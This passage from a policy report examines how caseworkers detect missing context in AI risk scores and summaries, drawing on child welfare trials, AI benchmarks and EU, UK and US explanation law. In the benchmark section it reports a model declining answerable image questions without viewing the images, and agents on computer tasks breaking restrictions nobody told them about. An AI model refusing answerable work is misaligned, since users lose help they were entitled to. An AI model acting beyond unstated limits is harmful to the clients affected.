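It is also unclear whether the tool helped reduce the gap from 11.3 points to 9, because the county introduced it for all screeners at once and other policies changed around the same time. Fogliato and colleagues, who counted calls instead of children, found a gap of about 9 points both before and after. But they also found that the tool alone would have produced a larger gap, of about 15 points.

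A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better. Cheng and colleagues judged decisions by whether someone soon reported the child again or the county later removed the child from home. By that measure, the tool alone would have been right 51.0% of the time, while the screeners with the tool were right 46.5% of the time. However, the workers considered these outcomes poor measures of abuse. A second report may come from a feuding former partner, and a child may enter foster care because of a conflict with a parent. The workers looked for more immediate dangers, such as a home without food.

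### A randomised trial in Colorado

Hospital records can provide a more independent measure of harm, because child welfare workers don't decide what goes into them. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, used them in a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 reports. Software randomly assigned each family to one of two groups, and screeners could see risk scores for only one group. Families that were reported again stayed in the same group.

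Teams of about five people met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. After someone read a report aloud, a team member looked up the children's scores, and the team discussed the case until everyone agreed. To estimate the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years, the scoring tool relied mainly on the family's past contact with child welfare. It did not use the new report. The teams knew what kinds of data the tool used, but it did not explain why a particular child's score was high or low. They consulted the score in at least 73% of cases and were free to ignore it.

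Children later suffered less harm when the teams could see their scores. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children. They also had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17.

The evidence for these benefits is encouraging but not conclusive. The result for the index barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the result for injuries narrowly missed it. The researchers chose the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. They also found no clear change in the number of repeat reports or removals from home.

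When the teams could see the score, they seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or investigate high-scoring children more often. Children whom the teams did not investigate went on to suffer less harm if the team had seen their score, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising which families they could safely leave alone. When the teams ordered an investigation, the investigator found an injury in about 11% of cases with a visible score and 6% of those without.

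The teams' notes offer a clue to how this happened. When the score was available, the notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention matters such as siblings and custody, and about 4 points more likely to contain words such as "new" and "prior", which relate current events to a family's history. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those whose notes recorded uncertainty.

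Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the current allegation in light of that history. But word counts measure attention only indirectly, and seeing any score may have reminded teams to consider the family's past.

The trial also suggests that scores and people's judgement can moderate each other. Without scores, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk far more often than other children with similar risk, but with scores the rates were close. Only about 170 of the children were Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

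Workers can therefore benefit from a score without an explanation. But the trial had no group that received explanations with its scores, so it can't show whether they would have increased or reduced the benefit.

### When workers supply their own explanations

Recordings from another Colorado county suggest that scores had much less influence there. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in which Douglas County teams discussed 207 reports. The teams could see a similar risk score for a randomly chosen subset of the reports.

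The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team took a child's unexplained cuts more seriously after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team had dismissed an allegation of sexual abuse because colleagues were already handling a report about the child. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted those colleagues to the new allegation.

Teams accepted scores that agreed with their view, and the researchers found no instance of anyone questioning one. Teams found mid-range scores uninformative, and one caseworker called them "useless". When a score conflicted with their decision, teams usually looked for reasons the tool was wrong.

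Some of these reasons were good. One team decided not to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the concerns on its record were old and the agency had already looked into them. Other reasons were guesses. One caseworker thought a score was low because the only history was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records.

A faithful explanation could have corrected that guess. A list of factor contributions, like the one Sibyl showed screeners in Larimer County, would not have included the charge. Without such a list, the teams made up their own explanations, which tended to support what they had already decided.

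The results from the two Colorado counties conflict less than they seem to. In Douglas County, teams were supposed to form a view before they looked at the score, so the score could do little except confirm or challenge that view. In the trial county, teams saw the score before their main discussion, when it could still influence what they talked about. Eiermann and colleagues looked for changed decisions, but a score could lead a team to ask better questions without changing its decision.

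Neither study found that teams investigated high-scoring children more often, yet children's health improved in the trial, so a weak link between scores and decisions doesn't prove that scores are useless. The Douglas County recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, when some caseworkers admitted they hadn't read the training materials. The randomised trial is better evidence on whether scores help children, but the transcripts are more useful for studying how workers handle disagreement because they record the discussions themselves rather than people's later memories of them.

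In Allegheny County, decisions moved closer to the scores. After the county introduced the tool, screeners investigated 77% of the calls that met the threshold for a flag, up from 65% of similar calls before. The flag may be one reason, because screeners need a supervisor's approval to override it, which makes disagreeing more work.

### What changes when the tool writes a summary

In all four studies, workers had information from outside the tool. They had the new report, which the score did not use, and could open the family's records. Workers who read a model-written summary instead of the report and the records could lose both advantages. None of the four studies tested a summary, so this is an inference from how the workers corrected the scores.

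Suppose the Allegheny fault had affected a language model's summary. The queries return zeros, and the model writes, "The family has no previous reports." A screener with several calls waiting accepts this. If she asks for a reason, the tool can give a faithful explanation that the data it received contained no previous reports. To catch the mistake, she would have to open the records, which is the work the summary is supposed to save her.

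A simple formula shows how much depends on whether she still does so. Let e be the share of cases in which the tool's output lacks an important fact that is in the file. Let r be the share of those cases in which the worker reads the file anyway, and s the chance that she finds the fact when she does. The share of all cases in which she misses the fact is

e × (1 − r × s)

Suppose, for illustration, that e is 10% and s is 80%. If workers read the file in nine out of ten of these cases, they miss the fact in 2.8% of all cases. If they read it in two out of ten, they miss it in 8.4%. To get back to 2.8%, the developer would have to cut the summary's omissions by two-thirds.

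This comparison assumes that workers without a summary would read the file. Many, like the homelessness caseworkers, don't have time, so a summary could still leave them better informed. The Colorado trial offers some support for this, since even a single score based on a family's history seems to have helped teams think about the present. But a score of 17 doesn't show what happened to a family, so a team that wants to know still has to read the file, whereas a summary may make reading it seem unnecessary.

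A language model's gaps are also less predictable. The risk scores never used the new report, but a language model may use an allegation in one case and overlook it in the next.

Giving the model more information would probably make its output more accurate, but it would leave workers with less to add. Grimon and Mills think their result may have depended on the workers having some information the tool lacked. The caseworkers in the benefits trial, who had no such information, often failed to catch the simulated chatbot's mistakes. Eiermann and colleagues leave open what will happen when newer AI tools also analyse the written allegations.

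### Time and practice

Workers need time to find context for themselves. In Douglas County, teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about three on the family's history and four and a half on the new allegation. This isn't long, but the procedure required them to review the history and the allegation before they saw the score.

None of the four studies varied the workload to see how it affected workers' ability to correct the tool. Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. If a service uses the time saved by summaries to give each worker more cases, workers will have less time to check each summary against the file.

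Workers also need to know how to read a file. Many of Allegheny's screeners had learned to decide from the raw records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started later would catch the same errors, but their data end in 2017, too early to answer. Cheng and colleagues still saw workers overrule scores in 2021, although some of them may have learned the job before the tool arrived. Grimon and Mills note that turnover in child welfare is high, so an agency could soon have few people left who have worked without a score.

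Their own trial found no sign that teams became too dependent on the tool. The benefits were similar for children whenever they entered during the first three-quarters of the trial, and there was little time left to measure benefits for those who entered in the final quarter. But the trial kept the teams in practice, because the software withheld the scores of a random share of families and the same pool of workers regularly had to judge those cases without them. Staff who get a summary of every case will not get that practice, and a worker who has rarely read a full file may not know what a good summary should contain.

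## What can expose missing context besides an explanation?

Allegheny County's screeners corrected the tool's scores because they had other sources of information and were used to reading them. A service whose staff have less time or experience could design its tools to make missing context easier to find.

### Telling workers what the model has not seen

A tool can state which information was missing from its prompt. For example, as suggested earlier, a probation summary should include a warning that the tool was not given the court papers. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, by Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, tested whether such notices improve people's judgements.

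The researchers asked 664 adults in the United States to predict the sale prices of 24 houses. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a prediction from a model that had only five of them. The model lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. It was about 70% accurate, and would have been about 81% accurate with all eight facts. Participants learned the true price after each guess for the first 12 houses. They got no feedback on the other 12, which the researchers used to measure performance.

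One group received no notice about the missing facts. Another received a single notice at the start. A third received that notice and also saw a reminder beside every house, with the three facts highlighted.

| Notice | How much closer participants were to the true price than the model, on average |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, at the start | $15,560 |
| At the start and beside every house | $20,226 |

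Participants in all three groups improved on the model's predictions, but neither kind of notice made a statistically significant difference to their overall accuracy. Even without a notice, participants learned to adjust those predictions for the bathrooms and the finish.

The effects depended partly on experience. About a quarter of participants had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale. In the groups without reminders, they tended to rely on their own judgement, and one ignored the model's predictions because "they were missing information". With constant reminders, they were more likely to combine the model's prediction with the facts it lacked. Among less experienced participants, the single notice slightly increased errors. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it lowered their trust in the model without showing them how to use it better. The constant reminders did not have this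 effect, perhaps because they showed exactly which facts to adjust for.

A notice might help caseworkers more than it helped these participants, because a case can involve hundreds of facts and caseworkers rarely get quick feedback. But the participants had the missing facts in front of them, whereas a caseworker who learns that the tool wasn't given the court papers still has to open them.

A caseworker could also count the same information twice. The type of heating was strongly related to a house's price, but adding it to the model would have improved accuracy by less than one percentage point because the other facts already conveyed most of the same information. Similarly, if a caseworker learns that a risk score leaves out rent arrears, she might raise her estimate of the risk even though the score already reflects the client's low income.

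Notices about missing information work best for facts that are in the file but not in the prompt, because the software that assembles the prompt can list what it left out. They can also point to topics that nobody has recorded, such as transport. They can't show whether the model ignored a fact it received.

Showing workers the relevant facts themselves may help expose missing context. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared this approach with one-sentence explanations of an AI's recommendation, using data from 180 people. Both approaches led to similar final decisions, but people who saw the facts relied less on wrong recommendations and were better at identifying when the AI made mistakes. The data for two of the four groups came from earlier experiments, so other differences between the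 groups could have contributed to the results.

### Measuring what workers know that the tool doesn't

A service can also look for missing context across many cases. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure how much useful information people's decisions contain that a model's output lacks. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) developed the method further. Both papers assume that any information people use will eventually show up in their decisions.

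The method uses the same ideal decision-maker as the earlier argument about explanations. Write R(D) for the average result she achieves when she sees only the tool's output, D, and R(D, V) for the result when she also sees the workers' own judgements, V. The value that the judgements add is

R(D, V) − R(D)

Suppose a tool gives 60 families the same low risk rating, but 12 of them need a home visit. The penalty is 100 points for missing a needed visit and 50 for making an unneeded one. Before seeing the rating, caseworkers recorded concerns about 15 of the families, and 10 of those 15 need a visit.

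| Policy | Needed visits missed | Unneeded visits made | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit nobody | 12 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Visit everybody | 0 | 48 | 2,400 |
| Visit the families the caseworkers were worried about | 2 | 5 | 450 |

With only the tool's rating, the best policy is to visit nobody. Using the caseworkers' judgements reduces the loss by 750 points, or 12.5 per family. The agency now knows that the caseworkers had useful information the tool lacked, even if nobody wrote it down. It could interview them about the ten families to find out what that information was.

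In the 2025 paper, researchers applied the method to chest X-rays, using blood tests as the correct answers. For all five AI models tested, the radiologists' reports and the model's predictions each added information to the other.

The method can also show what information people fail to use. In a study of faked videos, an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, while the judgements of people working alone contained about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, the figure rose only to about 30%. The 2024 paper found that the AI made good use of flickering faces, a sign of fakery that people underused even after seeing its predictions.

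The researchers then tested whether people do better when a tool highlights what the model can add to their judgement. In the experiment, 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing a model's prediction. The model had access to two facts that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret. The prediction reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points on its own, 5.88 points with an ordinary feature attribution and 6.94 points when the display also highlighted where the model had information that people tended to lack. The improvement is modest, and the researchers had designed the task so that the model would have something to add. Nobody has yet shown that it helps to highlight information that a caseworker is likely to have and the model lacks.

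The method would be hard to apply in human services. It requires many past cases with known outcomes, and child welfare agencies often don't learn what happened to families they chose not to investigate. It also measures value on average, so a caseworker can't use it to check whether a particular summary has a gap.

### Getting the model to ask or decline

A model's output can include a question about a fact that nobody has recorded, provided the model detects that the fact is missing and someone can answer. A question can also replace a wrong assumption, such as that the client in the pantry example has a car.

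Leading models are now good at recognising when they can't answer a question, provided the test explicitly lets them say so. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of questions about satellite images, allowed models to reply that the evidence was insufficient and showed how often they gave this reply to questions that required them to recognise something in an image.

| Model | Declined when the evidence was insufficient | Declined recognition questions |
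|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 attempts | 4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 39% |

Some models declined to answer far too often. When GPT-6 Astra declined a recognition question, it usually had not viewed an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. A casework tool that did the same as GPT-6 Astra might report that a file contains too little information without opening the relevant documents.

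Models may answer anyway when they aren't offered the option to decline, as the older ones in Su and Cardie's test usually did. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason improved their answers but made them less likely to decline when they should, though a carefully written instruction helped. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), seven reasoning models were worse than people at declining unanswerable questions, although they often identified the missing information early in their reasoning.

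Models find it harder to work out what to ask than to recognize that something is missing. In the logic puzzles that Huang and colleagues used, no model identified the right pair of missing facts more than 40% of the time. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only modestly. They often did better when they could spread their questions over several turns, because each answer could inform the next question. The order of the questions also mattered in medical cases. A doctor has to know whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing the right examination. When models asked in the wrong order, their final answers were less accurate even if they obtained every fact.

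The test closest to human services involves referrals. In *HoosierHelp*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a database of 3,971 services in Indiana and 240 conversations with simulated clients. The models had to ask about needs and practical limits, such as when clients were free and what documents they had, then search the database and choose a service.

Qwen3.7-Max was best at choosing the right services, and did so in 67.5% of conversations. GPT-5.4 was best at entering the client's full requirements into the search, but did so in only 38.75%. Models therefore often found the right service after leaving out or changing something the client needed. A caseworker who checked only the recommendations would miss these errors, which could matter for the next client.

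Accuracy fell for every model when no service met the client's original requirements and the model had to ask which requirement could change. Models had even more trouble with clients who contradicted themselves, for example by saying that Thursday morning was both possible and impossible. These clients would clarify if asked, but no model entered their full requirements correctly even 15% of the time. The simulated clients were simpler than real ones, and each need had only one correct service. The models are also older than those in the satellite-image test, so newer models may do better.

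The risks are greater when an agent acts without asking. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks with information removed. Success fell from 76.5% with full instructions to 19.4% when information needed for the work was missing. When the researchers removed only the restrictions on what the agents could do, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but broke the missing restrictions in every one they completed.

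An agent can hardly be expected to obey a rule it has never seen, and a human service could face the same problem. For example, if nobody has told an agent that a client's abusive partner opens her post, it could put her in danger by writing to her about a refuge place, even if it completes the task perfectly.

In three of the four software systems used to run the models, agents asked for clarification in only about 9% to 11% of attempts with missing or ambiguous information, compared with 27% in the fourth. The choice of software made more difference than the choice of model, which suggests that a service can influence how often its tools ask questions.

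Telling a model to ask for missing information can help, but the evidence is mixed. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt that tells models to identify missing information, ask focused questions when needed and state their assumptions. All four models tested with it scored higher on a set of medical tasks. But *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports that in an earlier test, telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. Training may be more reliable. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a model trained to judge when it needed help on programming and database tasks got better at both asking for help and completing the tasks.

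A service can choose some of the model's questions in advance. The clinician-written protocol that reduced risky replies to suicidal disclosures included an instruction to ask about immediate safety. A referral tool could likewise always ask about transport, phone access and whether it is safe to send letters. But no fixed list would include "Was Mark your co-defendant?", and a model that has never seen the court papers is unlikely to ask it.

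### Linking each sentence to its source

Some summaries let the reader click on a sentence to see the note or hear the part of the recording behind it. This helps catch invented statements. If a sentence about a client stopping her medication links to a discussion of her rent, the reader knows something is wrong. In the trivia experiment described earlier, links to sources also made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

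Links can expose some wrong assumptions too. An officer who clicks on "He is staying with a friend" would find that the man said only that he was back at Mark's place. She still wouldn't know that Mark was a co-defendant, but she would know that the tool added the word "friend", and she could ask who Mark is.

A link to the recording is more reliable than a link to the transcript, which may contain invented words, but it works only until the service deletes the audio.

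Links are much less useful for finding omissions, because the reader has to start from a sentence in the summary. Suppose a meeting contains 400 remarks and the summary has 15 sentences, each linked to two remarks. The reader can check every sentence by looking at 30 remarks. A threat that the tool left out is among the other 370, most of which were rightly omitted.

Software could display those 370 remarks, but someone would still have to decide which ones matter. Defining serious omissions in advance could narrow the search. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) includes a scoring guide that rates medical chatbots' answers by the harm their omissions could cause. An answer that leaves out an emergency warning sign gets the lowest score. A probation service could write a similar guide covering threats, changes of address and contact with victims, and have software search the unlinked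 remarks for these topics. The software would still miss anything that only someone who knows the case would recognise as important, and the earlier tests of automated checkers suggest that it would miss some of the listed topics too.

### Using readable rules where the decision allows it

For some decisions, a service can avoid using a black box. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. Rudin reasoned that an added explanation can't match the black box in every case, because if it did, the service could use the explanation as the model.

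Rudin also disputed the assumption that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful, well-organised factors, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. One of Rudin's examples predicts rearrest with three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use.

Readable models also have a fixed list of factors, which makes a missing one easier to notice. Rudin suspected that many judges did not know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, whereas the same omission would be obvious in the three rules.

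This approach suits benefits eligibility well because written rules already define which facts count. In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) combined a language model with the published requirements for 82 benefits and other opportunities in New York City.

1. Before the conversation, a language model turns each set of requirements into a short computer program.
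2. The program starts with an empty record of the household. It stops when it needs a fact that isn't there, such as whether the applicant is homeless.
3. A language model asks the applicant for that fact and adds the answer to the record.
4. The program runs again, and the process continues until it reaches a decision.

The program stops when a fact is missing, so the system can't fill the gap with a plausible guess, as ordinary text generation can. With this method, GPT-4o scored 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly awarded eligibility. It scored 35.7 when it reasoned step by step without the program and asked nearly the same number of questions.

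Both scores are low, but they come from 2024 models, and current ones would probably do better. The remaining errors included asking for a child's age without checking whether the household had a child, and overlooking cases such as children who live with their parents but are not their dependants for tax purposes. A model can also misread the requirements when it writes the program, but a benefits specialist can read the program and correct the error once for all later applicants.

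Requirements often change every year, sometimes without notice, so someone has to keep the programs up to date. Readable rules can also be unfair, though people can at least see them and argue about them. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write that agencies without a predictive model usually rely on priority categories. They cite research on American housing vouchers in which these categories combined health needs with local ties and traditional ideas about who deserves help.

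Rudin's argument is hard to apply to case notes and conversations. Nobody can write a short set of rules for what mattered in an hour-long meeting, because the important fact may be something nobody anticipated. A service that wants a written summary has to have either a language model or a person write it.

A service can still limit what the language model does. In Toles and colleagues' system, the model conducts the conversation and a program makes the decision. But the model must also turn each answer into an entry the program can use. If an applicant says "I'm mostly at my sister's" and the model records stable housing, the program may give the wrong result even though it applies the rules correctly.

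### What each method costs in time

A notice takes seconds to read, but acting on it takes longer. In the earlier calculation, a five-minute check of one of 20 possible places saved an officer an average of only three minutes. Suppose the service finds that half of all missing facts are in the court papers, which the tool never reads. Checking them would then save an average of 30 minutes (0.1 × 0.5 × 600), so a notice that named the court papers would be well worth acting on. A notice that listed all 20 places would not help her choose which one to check.

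Checking source links takes longer than it seems. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 15 sentences uses five minutes, half the time the Ministry of Justice assumes is saved per meeting. She could check only the sentences that might change a decision, which would take about a minute.

Questions take up the client's time as well as the caseworker's. In the Indiana test, models averaged between 4 and 6.7 turns per conversation. If a caseworker needs 30 seconds per turn to relay the question and type the answer, that adds two to three minutes. Longer conversations were not reliably more accurate. When a model declines unnecessarily, the caseworker has to do the whole task herself.

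To measure what workers know, an agency would have to ask them to record a judgement before they see the tool's output. At one minute per case, 500 cases would take staff just over eight hours in total. The agency would then have to wait for the outcomes, perhaps for months.

Readable rules take little of a caseworker's time when they are up to date. The New York programmes depend on fewer than five facts about a household on average, though some need as many as 18. The specialists who maintain the rules do most of the work. If they miss a change, the caseworker may not notice until a client is wrongly refused, and may then spend hours helping with the appeal.

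## What explanation is owed to the person the decision affects?

A client who has wrongly lost a benefit wants the decision changed, so it helps her most to learn what the agency believes about her circumstances.

### Reasons for a decision and explanations of a model

Suppose a council stops a woman's housing support. It tells her in a letter that her household income is £1,900 a month, including £400 in rent from a lodger, and that the limit is £1,700. If the lodger moved out in May, she can see the mistake and prove it. A language model may have taken the £400 from an old case note, but she can win her appeal without knowing that.

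The letter gives reasons for the decision by stating the facts, the rule and how the council applied the rule to the facts. An explanation of the model would describe how the software produced the figure of £400, for example by identifying the passage that most affected it. Even a perfect explanation of that kind could leave her unable to appeal if the council never told her the income limit.

Giving the affected person the reasons for a decision is enough on its own if those reasons include every fact the decision depended on and whoever hears her appeal can examine the evidence afresh. Whether a model or a clerk made the mistake then matters little to her.

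Giving a person the reasons for a decision is not enough when one of those reasons is a model's output. "The system rated you as high risk" contains no fact that anyone can dispute. The person needs to know what information the rating used and how the rating would change if some of that information were different.

Explaining a decision is harder when a model has selected the facts that the official sees. Suppose a housing officer gives a family low priority because there is "no evidence of medical need", but the model's summary of their file left out a hospital letter. Her reasons accurately describe her own thinking, and the family will know to send the letter again only if they realise that she hasn't seen it. A copy of the summary would show them this more clearly than an account of the model's computation would.

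The reasons given to one applicant would not reveal a bias that shows only across many summaries. To find such a bias, a regulator or court would need information about the tool and many of its outputs.

Officials may also use a model to draft the decision letter. The letter could then give reasons that did not influence the decision, much as a model's explanation of its own answer can omit what influenced that answer. An official who signs such a letter has to check that it gives her actual reasons for the decision.

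### European Union law

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them. This right applies whether or not software made a decision, so it would normally cover the facts about a person in an AI-written summary. Under Article 16, people can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding their own statement. That is close to a legal remedy for missing context, but a person can use it only if she knows the summary exists.

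Article 22 is narrower and gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, each with safeguards. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. For automated decisions of this kind, Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

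The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested she might not be able to pay. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company thought this would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the national court or the data protection authority, which would decide what she could see.

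Explaining a decision by what would have changed it suits a credit score, where a company can report that the result would have been different with another €200 of income. With a language model that reads case notes, an agency would have to alter the notes, run the model again and report what happened. The person affected would also need to know which alterations to ask for.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a significant decision on output from certain "high-risk" systems and the person affected believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right therefore covers both kinds of explanation, of the model's part and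 of the organisation's reasons. The high-risk uses, listed in Annex III, include judging whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services.

It is unclear when people can start to use the right in Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. Under the amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, the main rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, lists no amendment to it. Read literally, the Act has therefore granted the right since 2 August 2026, its general start date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has also been postponed. Anyone who relied on Article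 86 before December 2027 would probably face the objection that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk yet.

Organisations that use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about people will also have to tell those people so. Because of the same delay, this simpler duty starts in December 2027.

### Rules and guidance in the UK

English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, but particular statutes often require them. Courts may also require them as a matter of fairness, as the House of Lords did in 1993 for prisoners serving life sentences who wanted to know how ministers had set their minimum terms. The reasons can be brief and need not explain how software works, but they must let the reader understand why the body decided as it did and what it concluded on the main points in dispute.

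The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. They allow such decisions more freely than before, though strict limits remain where a decision relies on sensitive data such as health records, as many decisions in human services do. An organisation that makes a significant decision this way must give the person information about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The EU court's 2025 ruling does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

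The algorithmic transparency register, where public bodies describe their tools, is based on government policy, not legislation. Central departments and some national agencies have to use it, but councils, which run most social care, are only encouraged to. Each record describes a tool in general, so people can't learn from it whether the tool was used in their own case. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reports in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. The committee calls the law "patchy and confused" and warns that some people harmed by AI will get no redress.

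On 20 November 2026, the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care jointly published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, the government's first guidance on AI covering both children's and adults' social care in England. The guidance is primarily for local authorities. It is non-statutory, so it gives service users no new right to an explanation, but they could cite it in a complaint if a council had ignored it without good reason.

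The Department of Health and Social Care listed governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight as key principles when it announced the guidance. Professional oversight is the closest of these to checking. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children and families, said that organisations must take responsibility for governing AI and supporting its use, which implies that individual social workers should not bear the duty alone. Consent and explanation belong mostly under data protection, where the binding rules come from legislation.

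The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance for care providers, *Using AI in adult social care* (September 2026), is more specific about checking. It requires a member of staff to review any care plan written with AI for accuracy. It also acknowledges limited evidence that generative AI can create truly personalised plans. But a check for accuracy may miss an omission, such as a resident's fear of baths. The resident or her family might notice the omission at once, so showing them the plan would be a useful check as well as a courtesy.

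Consent is an awkward safeguard in social care because a person who depends on a council for help with washing and dressing may not feel free to refuse when a social worker asks to record the conversation. Data protection law treats consent as valid only if the person gives it freely, so councils usually rely on their public duties as the legal basis for using people's data. People then have a right to object, but the council can continue if it has compelling grounds. The council still needs to tell them about the tool, because they can't object to it if they don't know about it.

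These questions remain unsettled in practice. The Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE) held discussions in July and August with technology suppliers, local authority staff and others in the sector for its *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026). Participants consistently raised concerns about consent, the legal basis for using data, and people's capacity to make decisions. They were also concerned about inference, where a tool derives something about a person that nobody said. A person with dementia may be unable to consent to the tool or correct what it infers about her, so someone else has to be able to do both.

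### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids states from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this to welfare benefits. New York City had been ending people's payments after a caseworker's review. Recipients could object in writing beforehand but could get a hearing only after the payments had stopped.

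The court ruled that the hearing had to come first. The city also had to give timely notice of its reasons, let recipients speak and question adverse witnesses, and have the decision-maker state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind them. Written objections were not an adequate substitute, partly because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case.

The ruling's reasoning about second-hand accounts also applies to AI summaries. The court thought it unsafe to rely on the caseworker to present the recipient's side to the official who decided, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against the recipient. The caseworker could easily leave out what the recipient thought most important. A language model has no stake in the outcome, but its summary is also second-hand, and a recipient who can speak directly to the decision-maker can supply what it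 lacks.

This protection varies in strength. In 1976, the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, after weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden on the government. Due process concerns the procedure as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee an explanation of the model itself. But an agency that can't identify the facts behind a reduction in someone's benefits will have difficulty giving adequate notice, whether or not a computer is the cause.

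### When a person reads the summary and then decides

Many of the strongest duties to explain apply only to decisions that software makes alone, but in most of the uses described so far, a caseworker or official reads the model's text and then decides.

| Source of the right | What the affected person can get | Does it apply when a human decides after reading an AI summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Right of access, EU and UK | A copy of the personal data in the summary | Yes, with exemptions |
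| GDPR rules on automated decisions, EU | Information about the logic, and in many cases human review | Usually not |
| Articles 22A to 22D, UK | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | Only if the human involvement was not meaningful |
| Article 86 of the AI Act, EU | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, if the system counts as high-risk |
| Duties to give reasons, UK | The grounds of the decision | Yes, where such a duty exists, but the reasons need not mention the summary |
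| Due process, US | Notice, reasons and a hearing | Yes, for protected interests such as welfare benefits |

The EU court narrowed the gap a little in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An agency that closed every case whose summary mentioned no danger might be drawing strongly on the summaries. But the ruling may not extend to summaries, because a score is a single value that a lender can act on, while a summary is text that the reader has to interpret.

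The AI Act also has a gap. A system on the high-risk list is not treated as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment. A supplier could argue that summarising a file is such a task. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which means using their data to evaluate matters such as their health or behaviour. A summary that rated a parent's reliability would probably count as profiling, but a list of events from the file might not, even though omitting one event could affect the decision as much as a wrong rating.

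The UK test of meaningful human involvement concerns who takes the decision, so it does not address contextual gaps in the facts that person has. An official might spend an hour considering a summary, disagree with parts of it and reach her own conclusion. Her involvement would be meaningful by any ordinary standard, but she would still not know about the hospital letter that the summary left out.

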